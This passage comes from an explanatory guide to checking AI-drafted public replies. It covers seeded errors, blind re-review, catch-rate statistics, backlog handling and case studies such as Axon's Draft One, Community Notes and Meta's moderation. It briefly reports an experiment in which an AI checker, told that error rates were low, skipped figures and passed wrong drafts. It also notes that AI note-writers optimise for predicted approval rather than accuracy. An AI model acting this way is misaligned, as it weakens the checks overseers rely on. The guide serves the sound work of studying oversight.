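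These changes add little time to sound drafts, but if reviewers reject more drafts because it is easy, some of those drafts will have been fine. If each redraft and new check takes five minutes, ten needless rejections a day would take 50 minutes. To limit them, the supervisor can read a few rejections each week and tell reviewers which were unnecessary. The desk shouldn't demand long justifications for rejections.

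A countdown that delays approval makes every draft wait longer without giving the reviewer anything to check. A ten-second delay on each of 240 drafts a day would use 40 minutes that the reviewer could better spend confirming figures.

### Two safeguards in use

#### Axon's Draft One

Axon, a US company that makes police body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. The officer then edits the draft and submits it as his own account. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes several measures meant to make him read the draft before submitting it. The last column of the table lists ways he could satisfy each measure without checking the facts.

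| Safeguard | How it works | Required of every user? | How to satisfy it without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks | The draft contains bracketed gaps where the recording lacked a detail. The software blocks a report that still has one | Yes | Delete the gap and leave the detail out |
| Inserted errors | The software adds absurd statements, which the officer must remove before he can copy or submit the text | No, each police department decides | Skim for the absurd sentence |
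| Minimum edits | The officer must change a set amount of text | No, and a department can make it a recommendation only | Reword harmless sentences |
| Sign-off | The officer types his name under a statement that he has reviewed the report | Yes, but each department can change the wording | Type the name without reading |

In an interview for *Reporting Live*, Axon describes the blanks as both a proofreading check and a cue to add information. Blanks are the best of the four ideas for public content because each blank marks a specific missing fact. For example, a city notice might read "The road will reopen on [date not found]". This works only when the AI system detects that a fact is missing, and it did not do so in the recycling reply.

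The inserted errors are deliberately ridiculous. In one of the guide's examples, an international spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". An officer who deletes that sentence has looked at the text, but he may not have compared the rest with what he remembers, and he could still miss a wrong street name. Seeded errors used to measure a catch rate need to be much more plausible.

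An officer can copy up to half the draft into another records system, 250 characters at a time, before he has to sign off by entering his name. With a 2,500-character draft, he could copy 1,250 characters without signing.

ACLU (2024), a US civil liberties organisation, calls Draft One's protections "purported safeguards". EFF, a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, investigated the tool using public records and Axon's manuals. It reported in July 2025 that officers could quickly delete the blanks and that a bug had let them get round the safeguards at least three times. At the time, Draft One did not save its original drafts, so a department could not compare them with the finished reports to see what officers had corrected. EFF found little evidence beyond anecdotes about how well the tool worked.

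The 2026 guide lists a report on the retention of original drafts, which suggests that departments can now keep them. Comparing these drafts with the final reports would show how much officers edit. Finding out whether officers catch errors would also require checking the reports against the recordings. One feature in the guide, a transcript displayed beside the draft, has better support, although transcripts can also contain mistakes.

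#### Wikipedia's Content Translation

Wikipedia's Content Translation tool requires volunteers to make a minimum amount of edits to a machine-translated article before publishing it. The tool compares the volunteer's version with the machine translation, warns her if she has left too much unchanged, and blocks publication beyond a certain limit. The limits can differ between language editions.

The rule makes some sense for translation, because raw machine output often needs work throughout. But it measures how much the text changes, so a volunteer can satisfy it by swapping synonyms while leaving a mistranslated date in place. It can also delay careful volunteers as well as careless ones, because a good translation may need few changes.

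A minimum-edit rule would be a poor choice for the city desk because 95% of its drafts are fit to publish. Reviewers would have to change good text, which wastes time and can introduce errors. The rule could also block a real correction. Changing "open" to "closed" in a 40-word reply alters 2.5% of the words, which would fail a 10% minimum, while rewriting the greeting and leaving that error in place might pass.

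### A review form for the recycling reply

The form below, with invented details, shows the recycling reply going through a better-designed check. The reply is missing a source, so the software escalates it and hides the draft until the reviewer has written her own answer.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Item** | Reply 118, public answer to a resident, medium risk |
| **Times** | Entered the queue Friday 9:02; due 10:02; of no use after Friday 17:00 |
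| **Resident's question** | Is the recycling centre open on Monday? |
| **Reason for escalation** | The AI system did not retrieve the current closure notices |
| **Reviewer** | A. Novak. May approve, edit, reject or escalate |
| **Required sources** | Centre's web page: opened. Closure notices: found and opened by reviewer |
| **Reviewer's answer before seeing the draft** | No. Closed Monday for the public holiday, open again Tuesday at 8:00 |
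| **Draft, now shown** | "Yes, the recycling centre is open on Monday from eight to four. We look forward to seeing you!" |
| **Claim 1: open on Monday** | Closure notice: "Closed Monday, public holiday." Does not match |
| **Claim 2: from eight to four** | Web page: "Monday to Friday, 8:00 to 16:00." Matches ordinary Mondays only |
| **Does an exception apply to this date or person?** | Yes, the public holiday. Source: closure notice |
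| **Is anything missing that the resident needs?** | Yes, when the centre reopens |
| **Decision** | Edit and publish |
| **Reason, chosen from list** | Missing exception |
| **Final text** | "The recycling centre is closed on Monday for the public holiday. It reopens on Tuesday at 8:00." |
| **Second review** | Not required for this draft |
| **Follow-up** | Supervisor to hold other drafts about Monday's hours; centre to add the closure to its web page |
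| **Opened and decided** | 9:40 and 9:46; handling time 6 minutes |

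## Measuring whether review works

Managers can't tell from a high approval rate whether reviewers catch errors, and the same is true of the approval prompts in Claude Code. Managers tend to judge review by this rate anyway because the queue's software already records it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are flawed and reviewers never stop a sound one. A reviewer who catches every flawed draft approves 950 drafts, or 95%. A reviewer who catches 40% of the flawed drafts stops 20 and approves 980, or 98%, including 30 flawed drafts that are then published.

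A gap of three percentage points is hard to interpret because the quality of the drafts changes too. If the AI system produced only 20 flawed drafts in the next 1,000, the perfect reviewer would also approve 98%. A reviewer who rejected 50 of the original drafts at random would approve 95% but stop only two or three of the flawed ones.

The approval rate becomes useful when the manager also knows roughly how many drafts are flawed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends comparing how often people override a system with its measured error rate. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, similarly wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they assessed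 its output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that frequent corrections don't prove that review works either, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

### Seeded errors

With a seeded error, the manager knows in advance that the draft is wrong, so she can calculate the catch rate directly:

catch rate = seeded errors caught / seeded errors reviewed

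If reviewers catch 42 of 60, the catch rate is 70%. A somewhat better or worse team could get the same result by chance, so the desk should also report a range. One standard formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured catch rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96. Here it gives roughly 57% to 80%, so the desk can't tell whether it has met its 75% minimum for medium-risk drafts. With four times as many seeds, 168 caught out of 240 would narrow the range to between 64% and 75%. For high-risk drafts, even 54 caught out of 60, exactly the 90% target, is compatible with a true rate of 80%.

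A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seed. The manager therefore also needs to check how many sound drafts reviewers reject.

#### How many seeds to use

Airports have used seeded errors for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security screener reports it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

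The reliability of the scores is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication of skill, but an employer should have at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone. When the average detection rate was below 90%, reaching 0.7 took about 100 inserted images per screener. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images per screener over the whole study.

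If the city desk seeds three errors on each of 20 working days, each of its three reviewers sees about 20 a month. The Spearman–Brown formula, which matched the airport data well, predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If reliability is 0.7 with 100 seeds, it is about 0.32 with one month's 20 seeds. If the desk's reviewers differed as much as the screeners did, about two thirds of the variation in their monthly scores would be due to chance. The desk would need five months of results to reach 0.7 and nearly eleven to reach 0.8. It can use one month's results to judge the team, but it shouldn't discipline anyone over them.

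Seeds can also show when accuracy falls. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more inserted threats after ten minutes, and their detection rate then fell faster as the shift went on. The city desk could also compare detection rates early and late in a session, but it would need to combine several months of results. With 30 seeds in each half, the measured difference could be wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

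#### Making the errors realistic

Screeners who found more of the inserted images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Seeded errors can therefore measure a real skill. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the inserted images. Buser and colleagues conclude that inserted-image scores are better for comparing screeners or periods than for estimating how many real threats screeners would find.

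One reason may be that some inserted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 inserted images. They judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inserted into a bag. People who learn to recognise test items may start looking for signs of a test rather than for danger.

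The best errors to plant in the city desk's drafts would be real ones that reviewers caught in similar drafts in the past. The tester should include omissions, which are easy to forget because inserting a wrong number is simpler. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. Together the systems found 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. The test had no human reviewers, but the city desk's reviewers also have difficulty noticing missing facts.

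The mix of seeded errors can change the measured catch rate. Suppose the desk's 60 seeds are 40 wrong figures, of which reviewers catch 34, and 20 omissions, of which they catch eight. The overall rate is 70%. If real errors are three-quarters omissions and one-quarter wrong figures, the same reviewers would catch only about 51% of them. The desk should report the rate for each kind of error and weight it by how common that kind is in real drafts. It should also replace seeds that nearly everyone catches. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%, because the test then stops distinguishing good screeners from very good ones.

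Realistic tests can take a lot of work to make, as the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, found. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff added 973 fake cases to the normal workload between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 in that time and recognised 51 as tests. The signs they noticed included handwriting too neat for a police officer, consecutive case numbers, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold it. At a city desk, the equivalent signs would be seeds that always arrive at nine o'clock or always come from an unfamiliar account.

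The analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, but the tests revealed weaknesses in the laboratory's procedures. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the laboratory added a third check. A seeded draft can likewise test whether a reviewer notices an error and whether an escalation reaches the city's lawyer.

#### Keeping seeds away from the public

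If a seeded error reaches the public, the desk has published a mistake that it made on purpose. At the airport, a screener who reports an inserted image has to examine the bag again without it. A desk that put errors into live drafts would need a similar second review, which would delay the resident's reply. It is safer to use copies:

1. The tester copies a question that the desk has already answered, changes the details and writes a reply with one error.
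2. She records the item on a private list and gives it a hidden marker.
3. The publishing software refuses any item with that marker. As a second barrier, the reply's destination is a test page that only staff can see.
4. After the reviewer decides, the software tells her that it was a test and shows her the error.
5. At the end of the day, the tester checks the public pages against her list.

Before starting, the desk should approve a harmless marked item and confirm that the software blocks it. It should leave seeds out of its response-time figures and any data it uses to improve the AI system. The Houston laboratory similarly kept staff members' fingerprints and DNA profiles out of national databases. It also tells a police officer when it has used his name on a fake request, so that he doesn't give the test away if an analyst calls him. The desk should warn the relevant department for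 the same reason, and stop seeding during an emergency.

The laboratory recommends at least two full-time staff for its kind of programme, but errors in text take much less work to make than fake evidence. If the tester spends 15 minutes on each seeded error and a reviewer spends four, three errors a day take just under an hour of staff time.

#### Telling the reviewers

Reviewers should know that the desk seeds errors, how often, and what it does with the results, but not which items are tests. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones. *Blind testing in firearms* also warns that people may behave differently when they know a particular item is a test.

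The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the inserted images. *Human review*, the UK regulator ICO's guidance for auditors, also lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

Houston's analysts get a gift card for recognising a fake case and pay $1 for a wrong guess. They have to give their reasons, which help the quality staff make better fakes. However, the reward made analysts unusually alert to the programme. A desk that wants to measure ordinary attention should ask reviewers to report suspected fakes without rewarding them for it.

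Seeding may improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it, since one purpose of the airport images is to make threats appear more often. Three seeds a day would raise the share of flawed drafts at the city desk only from 5% to about 6%, so any improvement in attention would probably be small.

### Blind re-review

Planted errors show how reviewers handle the kinds of mistakes the tester thought of. To find other mistakes, the desk can have an auditor check a random sample of published items without knowing who approved them or whether the first reviewer changed them. Including some rejected drafts keeps the auditor from assuming that every item was approved, and shows how many rejections were unnecessary.

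The desk can then estimate its catch rate on real errors:

catch rate = flawed drafts stopped / (flawed drafts stopped + estimated flawed drafts published)

Suppose the desk handles 4,800 drafts in a month. Reviewers correct or reject 144 flawed drafts and publish the other 4,656. The auditor checks 300 of the published drafts and finds six flawed, or 2%, which suggests that the desk published about 93 flawed drafts. The catch rate is then 144 / (144 + 93), or 61%. This estimate is imprecise because six in 300 is compatible with a true flaw rate of 0.9% to 4.3% among published drafts, which would put the catch rate between about 42% and 77%.

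The auditor also misses errors. If she finds only 80% of those in her sample, the true catch rate is about 55%. She should therefore have more time than the reviewers and look for the answer herself before reading the published text. At eight minutes each, 300 checks take two hours every working day for a month, so a small desk may have to spread them over several months.

A sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the rule Lijo (2026) gives in *Counting the Bandages*, an auditor needs about 3/*q* checks without an error to claim with 95% confidence that an error rate is no higher than *q*. That means 300 error-free checks for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. The city desk publishes fewer than 500 high-risk items a month, so even an auditor who checked every one would need more than six months to support a claim of 0.1%.

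The Houston laboratory has also tried hiding the first decision. In its firearms section, the second examiner can normally read the first examiner's notes, but in 40 cases the laboratory hid them. The two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of those cases and settled all eight by discussing the evidence, without a third examiner. The laboratory doesn't give a comparable figure for ordinary checks, so we can't tell how many of the eight disagreements would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

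For a queue of AI classifications, the sample must also include items that the software never flagged, since reviewers don't see those.

### Decision time

Comparing decision time with reading time can show that a reviewer did not read a draft. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* measured a similar speed of 252 words a minute. Looking for mistakes can take longer. In some of the older tests Brysbaert describes, students who had to mark a word that didn't fit averaged from 130 to more than 300 words a minute, depending on the test and the difficulty of the text.

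| Type of reading | Words a minute | Time for a 400-word draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fast end of the usual range | 300 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Average for non-fiction | 238 | 1 minute 41 seconds |
| Slow end of the usual range | 175 | 2 minutes 17 seconds |
| Marking a word that doesn't fit, slowest test | 130 | 3 minutes 5 seconds |

These times don't include opening a source. If the reviewer also reads 300 words of source material at average speed, she needs almost three minutes before comparing anything.

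The desk could look into any approval of a 400-word draft that took less than 80 seconds. To read the draft in under 24 seconds, a reviewer would have to read more than 1,000 words a minute, which Brysbaert, citing earlier research, describes as impossible without a severe loss of understanding. The manager should count these fast approvals instead of relying on the average review time. If eight drafts are approved in ten seconds each and two are left open for 19 minutes each, the average is about four minutes, which looks normal.

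A long decision time doesn't show that the reviewer checked anything. Decision time is also little help in judging reviews of short replies, since most people can read 40 words in ten seconds.

Lijo argues that any time saved should be weighed against the extra errors that get through. In his experiment, an AI model checked another model's drafts, each containing nine figures. When he told it that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none before. This doesn't tell us how people would behave, but his calculation works for human reviewers too:

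break-even cost of an error = minutes saved / extra errors published

Suppose a new screen saves the city desk 30 seconds a draft, or 120 minutes a day, but lowers the catch rate from 75% to 65%. The desk then publishes 1.2 more flawed drafts a day, which means it saves 100 minutes for each additional flawed draft. The screen is worth having only if the damage from a published error, including the harm to residents, is less than the value of those 100 minutes.

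### Edits, agreement and complaints

Three other measures take less work than seeds or re-review and use records a desk may already have. They are also easier to misread, so they work better as early warnings than as proof.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the published text. Like Wikipedia's minimum-edit rule, it measures the size of a change rather than its importance. Deleting "We look forward to seeing you!" counts as six words, while correcting an appeal deadline from 28 days to 21 counts as one. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which doctors kept the pleasantries in AI drafts but changed the substance. The desk should have reviewers label each edit as a factual correction, a missing fact or a matter of style, and count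 these separately.

Agreement between reviewers shows whether they apply the same standard. When flaws are rare, reviewers will agree on most drafts by chance, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers separately decide on the same 100 drafts. Each rejects five, but only one draft is rejected by both. They agree on 92 drafts, but chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5. Kappa is 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports kappas of 0.67 and 0.66 for its study selection, which it describes as substantial. A low kappa can be a sign of unclear guidance. Reviewers with a high kappa may still be wrong, because they may share a mistake.

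Corrections and complaints come from real errors that somebody noticed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes measures for AI companies, recommends recording how serious each defect was, what kind of review the item had received and how long the defect took to surface. A city desk can record the same details, and it should count each error in the month it published the item, because a complaint may arrive much later.

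Comparing complaints with re-review results shows roughly how many errors go unreported. If re-review suggests that the desk published 93 flawed drafts in a month and residents reported nine, about nine in ten went unreported. If the city then adds a "report an error" button and complaints double, the drafts may be no worse than before.

### Reading the measures together

The table lists possible explanations to investigate when several measures point the same way. These explanations are inferred from how the measures work, and nobody has tested the table as a diagnostic tool, so the manager should look at individual drafts before acting on it.

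| What the figures show | Likely fault | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|
| High approval, decisions faster than reading time, low catch rate | Rubber-stamping | Whether it happens all day or only when the queue is long |
| High approval, normal decision times, low catch rate | Reviewers read the drafts but lack sources or knowledge | Which kinds of seeded error they miss |
| High approval, normal decision times, high catch rate, few errors in re-review | Probably none; the drafts are good | Whether the seeds are still hard enough |
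| Long waits, few changes, high catch rate | Too many sound, low-risk drafts in the queue, or too few reviewers | Which risk classes and escalation triggers add the most work |
| Catch rate falls late in a session | Tiredness | Session length and breaks |
| Catch rate falls when the queue is long, at any hour | Time pressure | Staffing and response-time targets |
| Reviewers catch most seeds, but re-review finds many errors | Seeds are too easy or recognisable | How the seeds differ from the errors in re-review |
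| Many edits, low catch rate | Reviewers improve the style and miss the facts | The share of edits that correct a fact |
| Low agreement, many escalations | Unclear guidance | The questions on which reviewers disagree |
| Many rejections, most of them unnecessary on re-review | Reviewers are too cautious, or the rules are too strict | The reasons they give for rejecting drafts |
| Few complaints, but re-review finds many errors | The public doesn't notice errors or can't easily report them | How a resident would report a mistake |

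## Handling a backlog and reducing review safely

On the first day of a backlog, the city desk has 120 drafts waiting. Another 40 arrive each hour, and the three reviewers together decide on 45.

hours to clear = drafts waiting / (drafts decided per hour − drafts arriving per hour)

If reviewers check 45 drafts an hour and 40 new ones arrive, clearing the backlog of 120 will take 120 / (45 − 40) = 24 hours of work, or three working days. If the desk cuts arrivals to 30 an hour, it will take 8 hours. Cutting arrivals by a quarter saves two thirds of the time because new drafts were using up nearly all the reviewers' capacity.

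These figures assume no interruptions. At the more realistic rate of 38 decisions an hour, clearing the queue takes 15 hours even with only 30 drafts arriving.

### Six ways to shrink the queue

| Response | Example | Hours to clear | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft less | Arrivals fall from 40 to 30 an hour | 8 | Some residents get no reply unless staff write one |
| Drop stale drafts | 40 of the 120 are no longer useful | 16 | A resident who still needs an answer never gets it |
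| Add a reviewer | Four people decide 60 an hour | 6 | The newcomer may not know the subjects |
| Narrow the escalation triggers | Four drafts an hour get a 4-minute check instead of a 10-minute one | About 9 | Rare but serious errors get only an ordinary check |
| Let a model pre-check | It rejects one draft in six, including those already waiting | About 9 | It shares the drafting model's mistakes |
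| Shorten each review | Checks take 3 minutes instead of 4 | 6 | Reviewers miss more errors |

Adding a reviewer and shortening each review clear the queue equally fast, but shorter reviews may miss more flawed drafts. About 18 of the 360 drafts decided in those six hours are flawed. If hurried checks lower the catch rate from 75% to 50%, the team publishes nine of them instead of four or five.

The desk should start by drafting less and dropping stale drafts, which together clear the queue in about 5 hours 20 minutes without rushing any checks. The AI system can stop drafting optional posts and replies to comments that don't need one. Someone should look at each stale draft before dropping it, count it as late and tell the resident if she is still waiting.

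A model pre-check saves reviewers' time only if it removes bad drafts without removing many good ones. Adding more models may not help much. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of reviews of scientific papers, found that AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did. After a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference, 49.4% of survey respondents said the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

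Retries can weaken a pre-check further. On X, a system that drafts fact-checking notes tries again up to ten times if automatic checks reject a draft, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). If a check has an independent 10% chance of passing each flawed draft, at least one of ten flawed drafts will get through about 65% of the time. A desk should allow one retry at most and then give the question to a person.

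### Which drafts to open first

If reviewers take the oldest draft first, a new draft waits 2 hours 40 minutes behind the 120 already in the queue. The queue shrinks by only five drafts an hour, so the wait stays above an hour for the next 15 hours of work. About 600 more drafts arrive in that time, and those with a one-hour target miss it. Ordering drafts by due time works well on a normal day but has much the same effect in a backlog.

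Reviewing the newest drafts first keeps most new ones on time and confines the delay largely to the original 120. The largest AI writer on X orders its work this way because a note on a fresh post reaches more people. At the city desk, however, the residents who asked first would wait longest, some for three days.

As a compromise, reviewers can skim the 120 drafts in the backlog once, pull out safety warnings, benefits questions and legal deadlines, and deal with those first. The desk sends the other residents a pre-approved fallback, such as a telephone number. Reviewers then take new drafts as they arrive and use any spare time for the old ones.

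### A company that doubled its output

Temporary measures don't help if the AI system permanently produces more than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. These are proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them.

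The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Because more people were also submitting them, the company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with... | Before | After |
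|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

If these shares apply to the same periods as the volumes, 11 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This pattern suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and read the extra work much less closely, although a reviewer can also check a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

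At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's pull requests took at least 66 hours. That figure later fell, mainly because fewer pull requests went through careful review. Among pull requests that received a commented review, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. A desk that lets some drafts skip review should therefore report waiting times separately for the drafts that people still read.

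The quality measures did not get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes and were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss many defects, including those that appear slowly. Software also has automated tests, and engineers can reverse a bad change, whereas a city can't undo a resident's missed deadline. The result is therefore more useful to a city as a warning about reviewers' time than as reassurance about errors.

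### How Community Notes rations drafts

X's Community Notes had too few reviewers even before it allowed AI-written notes. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, but people still decide which notes appear, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed.

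AI writers produced 93 notes that September and 8,109 in February 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Most notes, by people or AI, never received enough ratings for a decision. By May, eight AI contributors were writing just over half of all visible notes, the news site Indicator found. An earlier count in the Columbia Journalism Review put the share from eight such accounts at 5% to 10% a day.

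X's response is to ration the drafts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the rules, which they help to run. A new AI writer first submits 50 practice notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a test for abuse, and a model estimates whether people would find them helpful. After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate:

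hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes

The calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

The largest AI writer, which Miller and colleagues' own team built, also discards most of its drafts before any volunteer sees them. In June 2026 it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from the largest list of candidates and submitted notes for 8,981. Raters approved notes on 946 of those posts. If early ratings are poor, another model deletes the note, sometimes after only three ratings. Overall, this writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but used 22% of the ratings. R Street Institute, an outside organisation, also found that AI notes used fewer ratings, at 304 for each note shown compared with 908 for human notes.

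These figures show that an AI system can be selective about what it sends to people. They are weaker evidence that the notes are accurate, because the system learns to predict approval, and a true note that annoys one group of raters may never appear. Approval also depends on how many ratings a note gets. In a field test of a different AI writer, X showed 13.07% of the AI's notes, compared with 18.02% of human notes, partly because the AI's notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026).

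The city desk could limit how many drafts the AI system writes on each subject and raise the limit as the drafts improve. It should not base the limit on approval rates, because the system would then be allowed to write more if reviewers simply approved everything. Blind re-review would be a safer basis. Residents who ask a question also expect an answer, whereas X has promised no one a decision on a note and can leave it undecided indefinitely.

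### What Meta removes from its queues

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it was using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. This let reviewers concentrate on posts more likely to break them.

Meta has since gone further, promising in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to let AI lead enforcement only where it has consistently done better than existing methods in every test. It compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, sets accuracy standards and keeps monitoring after launch. People still make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account. This order is sensible, but Meta doesn't publish the standards or say what result would bring human review back.

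The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that language models have already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta wants AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more real violations. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), these figures come from internal tests with no published method or independent check. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian described "skeleton teams", wrongly removed posts and users who struggled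 to reach anyone who could help. Both accounts can be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average but still do badly in some languages, and a wrong removal does more harm if nobody is left to correct it.

Meta's published error rates also don't settle whether it was safe to shorten the queues. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one removal in ten was wrong. Those errors are harmless posts taken down, but the danger in skipping review is that harmful posts stay up. To measure that danger, Meta would have to have people check a sample of the posts it took out of the review queue and report how many violations they found. A city desk that lets some drafts skip review needs the same figure for those drafts.

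### Must a person approve everything?

Supporters of universal approval argue that someone has to answer for whatever an organisation publishes. If a false notice costs a resident money, she should be able to find out who approved it, and that person should have had the power to stop it. Universal approval also means that nobody has to predict which drafts are safe, which is difficult. If reviewers have stopped reading carefully, supporters can argue that the organisation should improve the review or publish less.

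Supporters of selective review reply that a reviewer's approval means little if the reviewer didn't read the text. They can point to the Claude Code trial, in which few testers stopped a dangerous request. They argue that requiring approval for every draft mostly ensures there is someone to blame, and that reviewers would catch more errors if they checked fewer drafts more carefully.

Selective review catches more flawed drafts only if the extra time improves each check enough. Suppose the city desk's reviewers catch only a third of flawed drafts, as the doctors in the patient-message experiment did. If they read all 240 drafts, they stop four of the day's twelve flawed ones. If they skipped the 96 low-risk drafts and spent the same 960 minutes on the other 144, they would have 6 minutes 40 seconds for each instead of 4 minutes. Those 144 contain ten flawed drafts, so selective review stops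 more if reviewers catch over 40% of them.

An increase from 33% to 40% seems achievable, but none of the studies here tests it on public content. At the software company, human reviews covered a smaller share of the work, yet the remaining reviews also became less thorough because the volume grew faster than the time saved. Selective review works as its supporters intend only if the organisation uses the time saved for checking, not to publish more or cut staff.

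The argument about responsibility is strongest where an error can do serious harm. An editor can reasonably answer for a page of concert listings she hasn't read if she set the rules, sees the results of regular checks and can stop publication. Those safeguards would be a poor answer to a family that lost its housing benefit because of a reply no one reviewed. High-risk drafts should therefore keep individual approval even if reviewers miss many errors, while low-risk drafts can move to spot checks once the desk has evidence that they are good enough.

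### Moving a class to spot checks

The desk should make this decision in a quiet period, because in a backlog it will be tempted to accept weak evidence. He and colleagues likewise advise organisations to decide in advance which work may skip human review. For the city desk, the procedure could be:

1. **Choose a narrow class.** "Library events taken from the city calendar" is better than "low-risk drafts". Name the person who will answer for it, and check whether the law requires approval or an AI label.
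2. **Run blind checks while full review continues.** An auditor checks 300 randomly chosen drafts exactly as the AI system wrote them, without seeing the reviewers' decisions or edits.
3. **Move the class only if she finds no serious flaw.** Set this rule before she starts, so that nobody can keep drawing new samples until one comes out clean.
4. **Keep checking a random sample after publication.** Software should choose the items, since staff might pick easy ones.
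5. **Restore full review when a stated condition occurs.**

The second step must use the original drafts, because published items include corrections that reviewers will no longer make once review ends.

By the rule given earlier for error-free checks, a clean sample of 300 puts the flaw rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, or below about 1.25% if the auditor notices only 80% of flaws. The chance that a class passes is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, where *q* is its true flaw rate, so the test is strict:

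| True flaw rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The desk's low-risk class as a whole would almost certainly fail, since two of its 96 drafts were flawed. Library events might pass, because their facts come from a single calendar. The sample should also cover at least a month, since 300 drafts from one quiet week may contain no cancellations or holidays.

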